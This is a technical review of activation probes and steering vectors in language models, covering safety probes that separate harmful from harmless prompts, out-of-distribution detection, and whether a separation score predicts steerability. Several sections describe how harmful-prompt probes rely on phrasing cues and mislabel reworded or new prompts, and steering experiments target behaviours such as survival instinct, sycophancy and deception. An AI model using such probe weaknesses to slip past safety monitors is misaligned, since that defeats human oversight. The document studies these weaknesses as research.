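*Silence the Judge* (2026) measures distance from the centroid at the last token, where incorrect attempts lay about four times as far away as correct ones. Of the attempts with a reported distance, 913 were correct and 34 incorrect. Correct attempts at a problem end in the same answer, so this distance may measure little more than agreement with the majority. On a problem that the model usually gets wrong, a common wrong answer might well form the central cluster instead.

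### Predicting the request or the response

A safety filter has to act before the model answers. In *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) looked for the layer where safe and unsafe prompts are easiest to separate. At every layer, they used Fisher's method to find the direction that best separated 250 safe prompts from 250 unsafe ones. They chose the layer whose direction had the highest AUROC on 100 other prompts and trained a linear probe there.

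The F1 score is high only if a probe catches most unsafe prompts and raises few false alarms. Probes on Llama 3.2 3B had F1 scores of 0.99 on prompts about finance, 0.98 on law, about 0.8 on social media and 0.74 on disguised hate speech. The best of several ready-made safety models scored 0.88, 0.80, about 0.7 and 0.67 respectively. Flagging every prompt would score 0.67 if half of the prompts were unsafe, so neither approach did very well on hate speech.

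The comparison favours the probes, because each one was trained on prompts from the same domain it was tested on. The "single direction" is therefore one direction per domain, and the study doesn't show that a shared direction would work for all of them.

The labels in this study describe only the prompt and don't record whether the language model complied or refused. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 unsafe requests and answers 95 of 100 safe ones. If we used a perfect detector of unsafe requests to predict a refusal for every unsafe request and an answer for every safe one, it would be right about 185 of the 200 responses. But it would be wrong about all ten unsafe requests that the model answers. The detector would still work as a filter that blocks every unsafe request, but it couldn't predict which of them the model would answer. To test whether activations can predict this, researchers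 would have to label the unsafe requests by what the model did, then compare the activations for those it answered with the activations for those it refused.

Ermellino and colleagues do claim that their direction helps to cause the model's decisions. They subtracted *α* times the probe's unit direction from the activations of unsafe prompts, gave the result back to the same probe, and found that its verdict flipped to "safe". With *w* and *b* the probe's weights and constant, the new reading is

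*w* · (*h* − *αw*/‖*w*‖) + *b* = *w* · *h* + *b* − *α*‖*w*‖

The probe's classification must flip once *α* exceeds the activation's distance from the decision boundary, whatever the rest of the model does. Moving the activation in random directions had almost no effect on the classification, as expected, because those directions are nearly perpendicular to *w*. The experiment therefore gives no evidence about how the model responds.

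### Inputs far from every centroid

In 2018, distance to centroids became a popular way to detect unfamiliar images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, computed a classifier's class centroids *μ*_c and the average covariance matrix Σ within its classes. They scored each new image by the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centroid:

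min over *c* of (*h* − *μ*_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*_c)

In the stretched clouds, the points (3, 15) and (8, 10) both lie 5 units from the concept centroid. Their Mahalanobis distances are 0.7 and 7.1, because concept inputs often differ from the centroid by 5 units in the second coordinate but hardly ever in the first.

Lee and colleagues tried to detect photographs of house numbers given to a CIFAR-10 classifier, using a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Using distance in the layer just before the output, they detected 55% of the house numbers, compared with 32% using the classifier's confidence in its answer. Combining several layers and slightly altering each image before scoring it raised the detection rate from 55% to 96%.

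The method later proved unreliable on larger classifiers. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) traced much of the problem to the length of the activations. The formula assumes that every class has the same bell-shaped scatter, but in many classifiers the lengths vary far more than this allows. Images with short activations got small distances whether or not they were familiar, so the detector could fail to flag even a single-colour image as unfamiliar.

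Dividing each activation by its length improved detection of unfamiliar images in 41 of 44 ImageNet classifiers. With thresholds that again accepted 95% of familiar images, the average share of unfamiliar images accepted fell from 42.5% to 34.9%.

The normalised distance is now a strong option for ImageNet classifiers, but it is not the best everywhere. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 detectors in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. On ImageNet, the normalised distance came first in 34% of comparisons, more often than any other detector. On smaller image collections, it usually beat the original version but rarely reached the leading group. Which detectors did well there depended on how unfamiliar the images were and how far the network's classes had collapsed to their centroids.

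A classifier can get an unfamiliar image right, and it can make mistakes on familiar ones. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier separately tested how well different scores detect mistakes on familiar images, and simple scores based on the output probabilities did best. The network's confidence therefore usually predicts these mistakes better than the position of the activation does.

### Near-perfect scores that fail on new data

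In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven language models to separate harmful prompts from ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The probes classified at least 98.8% of held-out prompts from the same datasets correctly. They got between 0% and 43% right on two new collections of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench, and 79% to 95% right on new harmless prompts, so they labelled most new prompts harmless whatever the content. Grammar may explain part of this, because the harmful training prompts were mostly questions, while Alpaca and the new harmful collections consist largely of commands.

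Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts with something innocent while keeping the sentence structure. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes trained on the original prompts still flagged 63% to 92% of the innocent versions as harmful. They also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to "kill" a Python process. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases scored 84% to 100% on matched data, so a near-perfect score on that data did not require understanding harm.

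When GPT-4o also reworded the innocent prompts, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had relied on the phrasing of instructions. But probes that classify most unfamiliar text as harmless would produce the same result, so a reworded set of harmful prompts would have been a useful control. When asked directly, the language models classified at least 96% of harmful and harmless prompts correctly, so they could evidently recognise harm even though the probes had learned easier cues.

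Accuracy probably exaggerates the failure, because a probe can rank harmful prompts above harmless ones, and so have a high AUROC, while placing both below its threshold. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) trained probes on all but one of 13 datasets and tested them on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC on HarmBench was 0.81, well above chance but far from perfect. The more varied training data may have helped too. An earlier study by Fomin found AUROCs 8 to 16 points lower on left-out datasets than on matched data.

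David and Fomin raised the HarmBench figure to 0.91 by adding an instruction to classify the prompt and recording the activation at the end of that instruction. The average gain over nine datasets was smaller, at most about four points. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign", and David and Fomin don't claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself.

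In the language model Olmo 3 7B, such cues were available before training began. Researchers computed difference-of-means directions between Alpaca prompts and seven kinds of harmful prompt, including violence, hate speech and privacy violations. With the model's weights still random, these directions separated held-out prompts from the same datasets with an AUROC of around 0.9. Rewriting the test prompts with different vocabulary lowered the AUROC to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some kinds of harm, but prompts about violence and privacy stayed almost perfectly separable.

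When the researchers instead used Wang and colleagues' pairs of harmful and innocent prompts with the same structure, the random model scored close to chance, and the AUROC generally rose during training. Olmo therefore does seem to learn something about harmful content, but the matched test data had obscured this because scores on it were high from the start.

Adding the early directions to the finished model's activations mostly made its text incoherent or failed to control how often it refused requests. Directions from about step 100,000 onwards changed the refusal rate predictably.

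## Does separation predict how well a model can be steered?

In the most common kind of steering, researchers add the difference-of-means vector to a language model's activations. This shifts the activations along the same line on which researchers measure the discriminability index *d*′, so steering is a favourable test for a separation score. Behaviours with a high *d*′ tend to be easier to steer, at least in multiple-choice tests. The raw distance between the centroids seems to predict steerability much less well.

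### From paired answers to a steering vector

Panickssery and colleagues introduced contrastive activation addition in 2024, and most later studies use it or a close relative. Braun describes the usual version, which uses paired two-choice questions like the earlier one about taking 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. If *a*⁺ and *a*⁻ are the activations at the letters of the impatient and the patient answer, the steering vector is their average difference over *n* questions:

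*s* = (1/*n*) Σ (*a*⁺ − *a*⁻)

For a new question, the researcher leaves out the letter, so that the prompt ends with an opening bracket, and adds a multiple of the vector at the same layer:

*h*′ = *h* + *λs*

To measure the result, the researcher takes the model's output score (logit) for the impatient letter and subtracts its score for the patient letter. This gives the logit difference *m*, and the effect of steering is

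Δ*m* = *m* with steering − *m* without steering

Suppose *m* is −2 without steering and 0.5 with it. The effect is 2.5, and the probability of the impatient answer rather than the patient one rises from 12% to 62%. If *m* had only risen to −1, the effect would still be positive, but the model would still prefer the patient answer. Braun also repeats the measurement with seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and fits a straight line through the average values of *m*. The slope of that line is the behaviour's steerability.

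The vector is computed from activations at the answer letter, but it acts one token earlier, at the bracket, when the model is choosing the letter. Braun points out that choosing an answer and writing the token after it probably require different computations. So even if the activations separate cleanly at the letter, the vector may not steer the choice at the bracket effectively.

### A third of the answers moved the wrong way

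Early results made steering look dependable because they mostly reported averages. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested individual questions on Llama 2-7B-Chat and Qwen-14B-Chat and found that steering often had the opposite of the intended effect. This was partly because the models favoured certain answers, such as "A" over "B" or "Yes" over "No", even though the training data was balanced. Behaviours that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other, which suggested that steerability depends more on the behaviour and its questions than on the model.

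Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tried to explain why some behaviours are easier to steer than others. They steered Llama 2-7B-Chat at layer 13, using the same 36 question sets as Braun's thesis, and tested each vector on 500 questions. About a third of all answers moved the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. For the six most steerable behaviours, the average effect was 2.74 and 17.5% of answers moved the wrong way. For the six least steerable, the average effect was 0.29 and 48.3% moved the wrong way.

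Besides *d*′, they measured directional agreement, the average cosine between each pair's own difference (*a*⁺ − *a*⁻) and the steering vector. It was 0.48 for the six most steerable behaviours and 0.19 for the six least steerable. Across all 36 behaviours, directional agreement had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the average effect of steering and −0.78 with the share of answers that moved the wrong way. Its correlation with *d*′ was 0.71.

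Behaviours with a higher *d*′ also had larger effects and fewer answers that moved the wrong way. Braun's thesis reports these correlations are statistically significant, though with 36 behaviours, a rank correlation of about 0.33 is enough to reach significance. All these results come from one model, one layer and one question format.

### How much of this is just a longer vector?

There is a simple reason why directional agreement might correlate with the size of the effect. If all the individual differences have the same length *L*, their average cosine with the steering vector is

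average cosine = ‖*s*‖ / *L*

Differences that point in many directions cancel out, leaving a short average. With cosines of 0.48 and 0.19, the individual differences would be about 2.1 and 5.3 times as long as the steering vector. Braun measured similar ratios, near 2 for the most steerable behaviours and above 4 for the least.

The individual differences had similar lengths across behaviours, so the least steerable behaviours had much shorter steering vectors. Braun used the same multipliers for every behaviour, so a small effect may be partly due to a smaller change to the activations. The same objection applies to *d*′, because its numerator is the length of the steering vector. A fairer test would rescale all the vectors to the same length.

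The share of answers that move the wrong way is better evidence. A longer *s* makes the change in an answer larger but doesn't reverse its direction, at least for small pushes. The correlation of −0.78 is therefore hard to explain by length alone, and it suggests that steering is more reliable when the individual differences agree.

Braun also found that raising the agreement doesn't necessarily improve steering. Braun built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some with an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. When the prompts had instructions and no answer letters, the individual differences agreed so well that vectors from only ten pairs nearly matched the final direction. Yet these vectors steered no better overall, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one kind of prompt were usually hard to steer with the others. Every question for a behaviour followed the same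 instruction, which probably explains much of the agreement. Agreement is therefore useful for comparing behaviours only if the researcher builds all the vectors the same way.

Separation along other directions is less informative. Braun also projected the activations onto the directions found by Fisher's method and by logistic regression. Both directions separated the positive and negative activations almost completely, even for behaviours that barely responded to steering, which is unsurprising with only 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each. The *d*′ along Fisher's direction did not correlate significantly with the *d*′ along the difference of means. This result is a reason to measure separation along the steering direction itself, although Braun concludes that separation predicts steering whichever direction is used to measure it.

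### Choosing a layer before steering

A developer who knows which behaviour to steer still has to choose a layer and a strength. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal et al., 2026) tested whether *d*′ could replace most of that search. The study covered five behaviours and three models. It used 300 pairs to build each vector, 50 questions to choose the settings and 50 for the final test. A full search over 22 layers and five strengths took 110 runs per behaviour, while steering only at the layer with the highest *d*′ took five.

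The table gives the percentage of answers that showed the behaviour without steering, with steering at the highest-*d*′ layer, and with steering at the best layer from the full search.

| Behaviour | Gemma-2-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic reward (impatience) | 24 / 98 / 98 | 68 / 86 / 100 | 34 / 90 / 92 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 44 / 84 / 92 | 86 / 100 / 100 | 32 / 78 / 90 |
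| Hallucination | 32 / 72 / 96 | 36 / 48 / 80 | 28 / 48 / 66 |
| Survival instinct | 68 / 80 / 84 | 46 / 78 / 78 | 48 / 80 / 80 |
| Sycophancy | 54 / 76 / 78 | 86 / 82 / 88 | 62 / 74 / 74 |

Steering at the layer with the highest *d*′ gave a median of 83% of the improvement from steering at the best layer. Trying the three layers with the highest *d*′ and keeping the best raised this to 97%, with 15 runs instead of 110. Hallucination was the main exception.

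The better-separated behaviours in the table also responded more to steering on average. Myopic reward, corrigibility and hallucination had a maximum *d*′ of about 5 to 10, and steering at the best layer raised them by an average of 48 percentage points. Survival instinct and sycophancy had a maximum *d*′ of about 1.7 to 2.5 and rose by an average of 20 points. These two had less room to rise, but steering closed only half of their remaining gap to 100%, compared with 83% for the other three. This fits Braun and colleagues' result in three newer models, though five behaviours are too few for a firm conclusion.

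The ranking of behaviours differed between the two studies, however. In Llama 2, myopic reward was among the nine least steerable of the 36 behaviours, and survival instinct was in the top half. In Hundia and colleagues' models, myopic reward improved at least as much as survival instinct every time. The studies used different models, layers and measures of success, so the cause is unclear, but steerability can't depend only on the questions.

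Hundia and colleagues then tested free text. They instructed each model to show a behaviour or its opposite, and built vectors from the paired responses. GPT-4o-mini scored the steered text, and the researchers excluded any setting that produced too many garbled responses. How well *d*′ identified a good layer depended on where they recorded the activations.

| Activations used to build the vector | Highest-*d*′ layer | Best of the top three |
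|---|---|---|
| Answer letter (multiple choice) | 83% | 97% |
| Average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Last token before the response | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

These are median shares of the best layer's improvement, and some cases were much worse. For survival instinct in Llama, with activations averaged over the response, steering at the best layer scored 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the best of the top three layers scored only 0.50. The comparison also lacks a simple baseline, such as a fixed middle layer or three random layers. If steering works at many layers, three random ones might do fairly well too.

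The results nevertheless fit Jain and colleagues' experiments on sycophancy. Adding directions at the best-separated layer reproduced much of the behaviour, but removing them there had almost no effect. A layer with high separation may therefore be a good place to add a concept even if the model doesn't depend on that layer's representation of it.

A measure that takes the output into account may predict steering better. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) applied each model's final output weights to activations from earlier layers, to see how far they already pointed towards the right token. Across 24 families of simple concepts, the peak of this measure had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 with steering success in five models. For choosing layers, the correlations were 0.63 to 0.92. In a demonstration on two models, steering at the recommended layer redirected the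 text, while steering at the middle layer had no effect.

*d*′ contains no information about the output weights, which may explain part of the difference. But Hundia and colleagues point out that Billa's measure needs a single correct token. That requirement is easier to meet for a capital city than for sycophancy, which can take many forms.

### Checking individual answers

Hundia and colleagues also tested whether an activation's position on the difference-of-means line shows if steering worked on a given input. They steered the model while it answered a question, then ran the question and answer through the unsteered model. If the resulting activation fell on the positive side of the midpoint, they predicted that the answer showed the behaviour.

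They scored the predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and −1 for complete disagreement. In multiple choice, the coefficient was 0.92 to 1.00 for the three behaviours with high *d*′ and −0.07 to 0.30 for the other two. *Predictable Steering*, a shorter version of the work by Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues, found that in Gemma the coefficient also rose and fell with *d*′ from layer to layer.

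This method checks an answer after the model has given it, so a developer can't use it to predict which inputs will respond to steering. In multiple-choice questions, the answer letter is already visible, and the activation only has to indicate whether that letter stands for the behaviour.

The failure at low *d*′ is worse than expected from *d*′. A *d*′ of 1.7 to 2.5 should allow about 80% to 89% correct classifications, which corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.6 to 0.8 with equal numbers of each answer. One possible reason is that Hundia and colleagues computed *d*′ on the same activations that defined the direction. With 300 independent inputs per set and an effective dimension of 300, chance alone would produce a *d*′ of about 1.4, so a *d*′ near 2 may be partly due to chance.

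In free text, the coefficient varied widely across behaviours, models and ways of building the vector. Averaging over a whole response may obscure the sentence that shows the behaviour, and the judge's scores are also noisy. *d*′ was therefore useful for choosing a layer in free text, but an activation's position on the line was not a reliable check on individual responses.

### Hard to steer, or hard to tune?

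A behaviour may look unsteerable because the researcher tried the wrong layer or strength. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* that this is often the problem. ("Rank-1" means steering with a single vector.) If they are right, myopic reward may have ranked low in Llama 2 because layer 13 was a poor place to steer it.

They studied 20 concepts, such as apathy and a habit of describing everything in terms of cooking, in three models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. They combined five pairs of contrasting prompts with 100 questions for each concept, giving 500 difference vectors at every layer. This follows the method for persona vectors, with free text instead of answer letters.

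Their main measure, alignment, is the average cosine between all pairs of difference vectors. With many vectors of equal length, it is roughly the square of Braun's directional agreement, which is the average cosine with the mean vector. Braun's values of 0.48 and 0.19 therefore correspond to alignments of about 0.23 and 0.04. Both measures tend to be high when *d*′ is high in Braun's data, but neither is a distance between centroids.

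Robertson and colleagues let a search algorithm try 50 combinations of layer and steering strength. A language model scored the results, and the researchers counted the trials needed to reach 95% of the best score found. Limiting the search to the 15 layers with the highest alignment reduced the average number of trials from 13.7 to 8.2. The best score changed by only 0.16 points out of 100 on average, but the limit noticeably lowered it for 8 of the 60 model-concept pairs, by up to 10.8 points. Searching fewer layers will usually be faster however one picks them, so a comparison with 15 random layers would show how much the alignment contributed.

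To explain why some concepts stayed difficult, the researchers split the disagreement between difference vectors into two parts. Different prompts may disagree about the same question, which better prompts could fix. Or the prompts may agree on each question but point in different directions for different questions, in which case no single vector suits them all. They define

granularity = average cosine within a question / alignment

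If the cosine between prompts is 0.8 on the same question but averages 0.4 over all pairs, the granularity is 2. A value near 1 means the direction is about as consistent across questions as within them.

Higher granularity went with a lower best score in Gemma 3 27B (rank correlation −0.46) and a longer search in Llama 3.3 70B (correlation 0.37). Both correlations are moderate, and the reported p-values probably overstate the evidence. The p-value of 0.003 for the 0.37 correlation is consistent with about 60 data points, but there were only 20 concepts. The 60 points may be three random starts of the search for each concept, which are not independent tests. With 20 points, the p-value would be about 0.11.

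### Fifty behaviours and no correlation

Bas and Novak reached the opposite conclusion about separation in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025). They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours in free text, including double spacing, pirate talk, extraversion, deception and impersonations of Marie Curie. They built each steering vector at layer 15 from five positive and five negative prompts with 20 questions each, and tried steering strengths from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 rated from 0 to 100 how strongly the responses showed each behaviour.

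Across 50 behaviours, separation had a correlation of −0.045 with the average score (95% confidence interval about −0.32 to 0.24) and a rank correlation of −0.122. Sampling error is therefore very unlikely to have hidden a correlation as strong as the 0.76 that Braun and colleagues found for directional agreement.

Bas and Novak are less clear about what they correlated. They describe separation in one place as the average difference between positive and negative activations, and in another as the difference between the judged trait scores of the positive and negative examples. If they used the trait scores, their result is not about activations. If they used activations, they appear to have taken the raw difference without dividing it by the spread.

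That choice could account for much of the conflict, because two behaviours can have the same raw distance but very different *d*′. Noise also increases raw distance. As Bas and Novak used more examples, the difference between positive and negative activations shrank but steering improved, as one would expect if noise made up part of the distance in small samples. This finding is a good reason to collect more data, but it isn't evidence against *d*′.

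Another problem is that they measured the level of the steered score, so a behaviour that the model already shows without steering can score highly even if steering adds nothing. Many of the responses were also poor. Coherence averaged 49.3 out of 100 with steering and about 88 with prompting, and relevance fell to 44.0. Hundia and colleagues excluded settings with too many garbled responses. Without that exclusion, a score averaged over many steering strengths partly measures how well each behaviour persists when steering is too strong.

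The ranking of behaviours depended on how Bas and Novak summarised the scores. Personas such as pirates and vegans scored higher than personality traits when each was steered at its best strength, but in the comparison with prompting, personality traits averaged 90.8 and personas 67.1. Because these rankings conflict, no predictor could correlate strongly with both.

The use of free text is a weaker explanation for the conflict. Robertson and colleagues also used free text and found a moderate link between geometry and the best achievable score, and *d*′ still identified good layers in Hundia and colleagues' experiments. But neither study correlated *d*′ with steering success across a wide range of behaviours in free text, so the format may still contribute to the conflict.

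The range of behaviours probably matters too. Braun's 36 question sets all have the same format, and most concern an assistant's opinions and character. Bas and Novak included public figures, for whom steering scored 51.4 and prompting the same model scored 89.1. A prompt about Marie Curie could move the activations a long way because it brings in physics, Paris and radium, but adding the average shift doesn't necessarily give the model access to the right facts. Such behaviours would have a large separation but steer poorly, which could hide a positive correlation among the others. Correlations within each category would test this, but they would be imprecise with only about ten behaviours per category.

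The study is good evidence against selecting behaviours by the separation measure it used, but so far it is only weak evidence about *d*′. The most useful next step would be to compute *d*′ on held-out examples of all 50 behaviours, choose a steering strength that keeps the text coherent, and measure the change from the unsteered score.

### Detecting a concept and steering towards it

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods instead of behaviours. Their benchmark, AxBench, uses the same large set of concepts to test how well each method detects a concept in text and how well it makes a model write about it. Simple methods based on activations, including the difference of means, were among the best at detection. But prompting was best at steering, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

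A direction can therefore detect a concept very well and still be a comparatively poor way to produce it. This is compatible with Braun and colleagues' findings, because better-separated behaviours may still be easier to steer within one method, even if that method steers worse than prompting on average. But a high detection score is not a reason to prefer steering to prompting. In Bas and Novak's experiments, steering matched or slightly beat prompting only for personality traits and for misaligned behaviours such as deception.

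### When a straight line is the wrong path

Contrastive activation addition moves every input by the same vector. That can't work for a concept whose values lie on a curve, such as the days of the week, which form a circle in some language models.

If Monday is at (1, 0) on a circle of radius 1 and the other days follow at equal angles of 51.4 degrees, the vector from Monday to Thursday is about (−1.90, 0.43). Adding half of this vector to Monday gives an activation that matches no day and is only 0.22 from the centre, whereas a path along the circle would pass through Tuesday and Wednesday. The vector also fails for other starting days. Adding it to Tuesday should give Friday, but the result is (−1.28, 1.22), which is well outside the circle and closest in direction to Thursday.

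A separation score can mislead in both directions here. Monday and Thursday may have a very high *d*′, although the vector between them doesn't mean "three days later" for any other day. And if a researcher compares all seven days with the days three later, the two centroids coincide and the average difference is zero, so there is nothing to steer with. A rotation of 154 degrees about the centre would move every day to the right place:

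*h*′ = *c* + *R*(*h* − *c*)

where *c* is the centre and *R* is the rotation. In Robertson and colleagues' terms, the differences would agree perfectly for the same starting day and cancel out across days, which is the extreme case of high granularity.

It is hard to know how many behaviours have such a shape. Hundia and colleagues cite Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who found that refusal occupies a cone of several directions instead of a single line. Braun suspects that behaviours that resist steering need a more flexible intervention than a constant vector. The low directional agreement fits that explanation, but badly matched training pairs could also cause low agreement.

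Adding a vector also changes an activation's length as well as its direction. Take an activation of (10, 0) and a steering vector of (0, 3):

| Multiplier | Result | Length | Angle turned | Original part after normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 3) | 10.4 | 17° | 96% |
| 5 | (10, 15) | 18.0 | 56° | 55% |
| 10 | (10, 30) | 31.6 | 72° | 32% |

Because of this normalisation, later layers respond mainly to the activation's direction. Doubling the multiplier from 5 to 10 turns the activation by only another 15 degrees, but shrinks its original content from 55% to 32% of the normalised length. This may be one reason the target behaviour in Bas and Novak's experiments grew and then faded as steering got stronger, while coherence fell throughout.

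Braun checked whether differences in length could explain why some behaviours are hard to steer. The lengths of the difference vectors varied by about the same proportion in steerable and unsteerable behaviours, but their directions agreed much less in the unsteerable ones. Robertson and colleagues recommend scaling every difference vector to length one before averaging, so that a few long ones don't determine the direction. Scaling and averaging don't give the right multiplier, and *d*′ doesn't either, because it stays the same if all the activations double in length. Researchers still have to find the multiplier by steering the model and reading what it writes.
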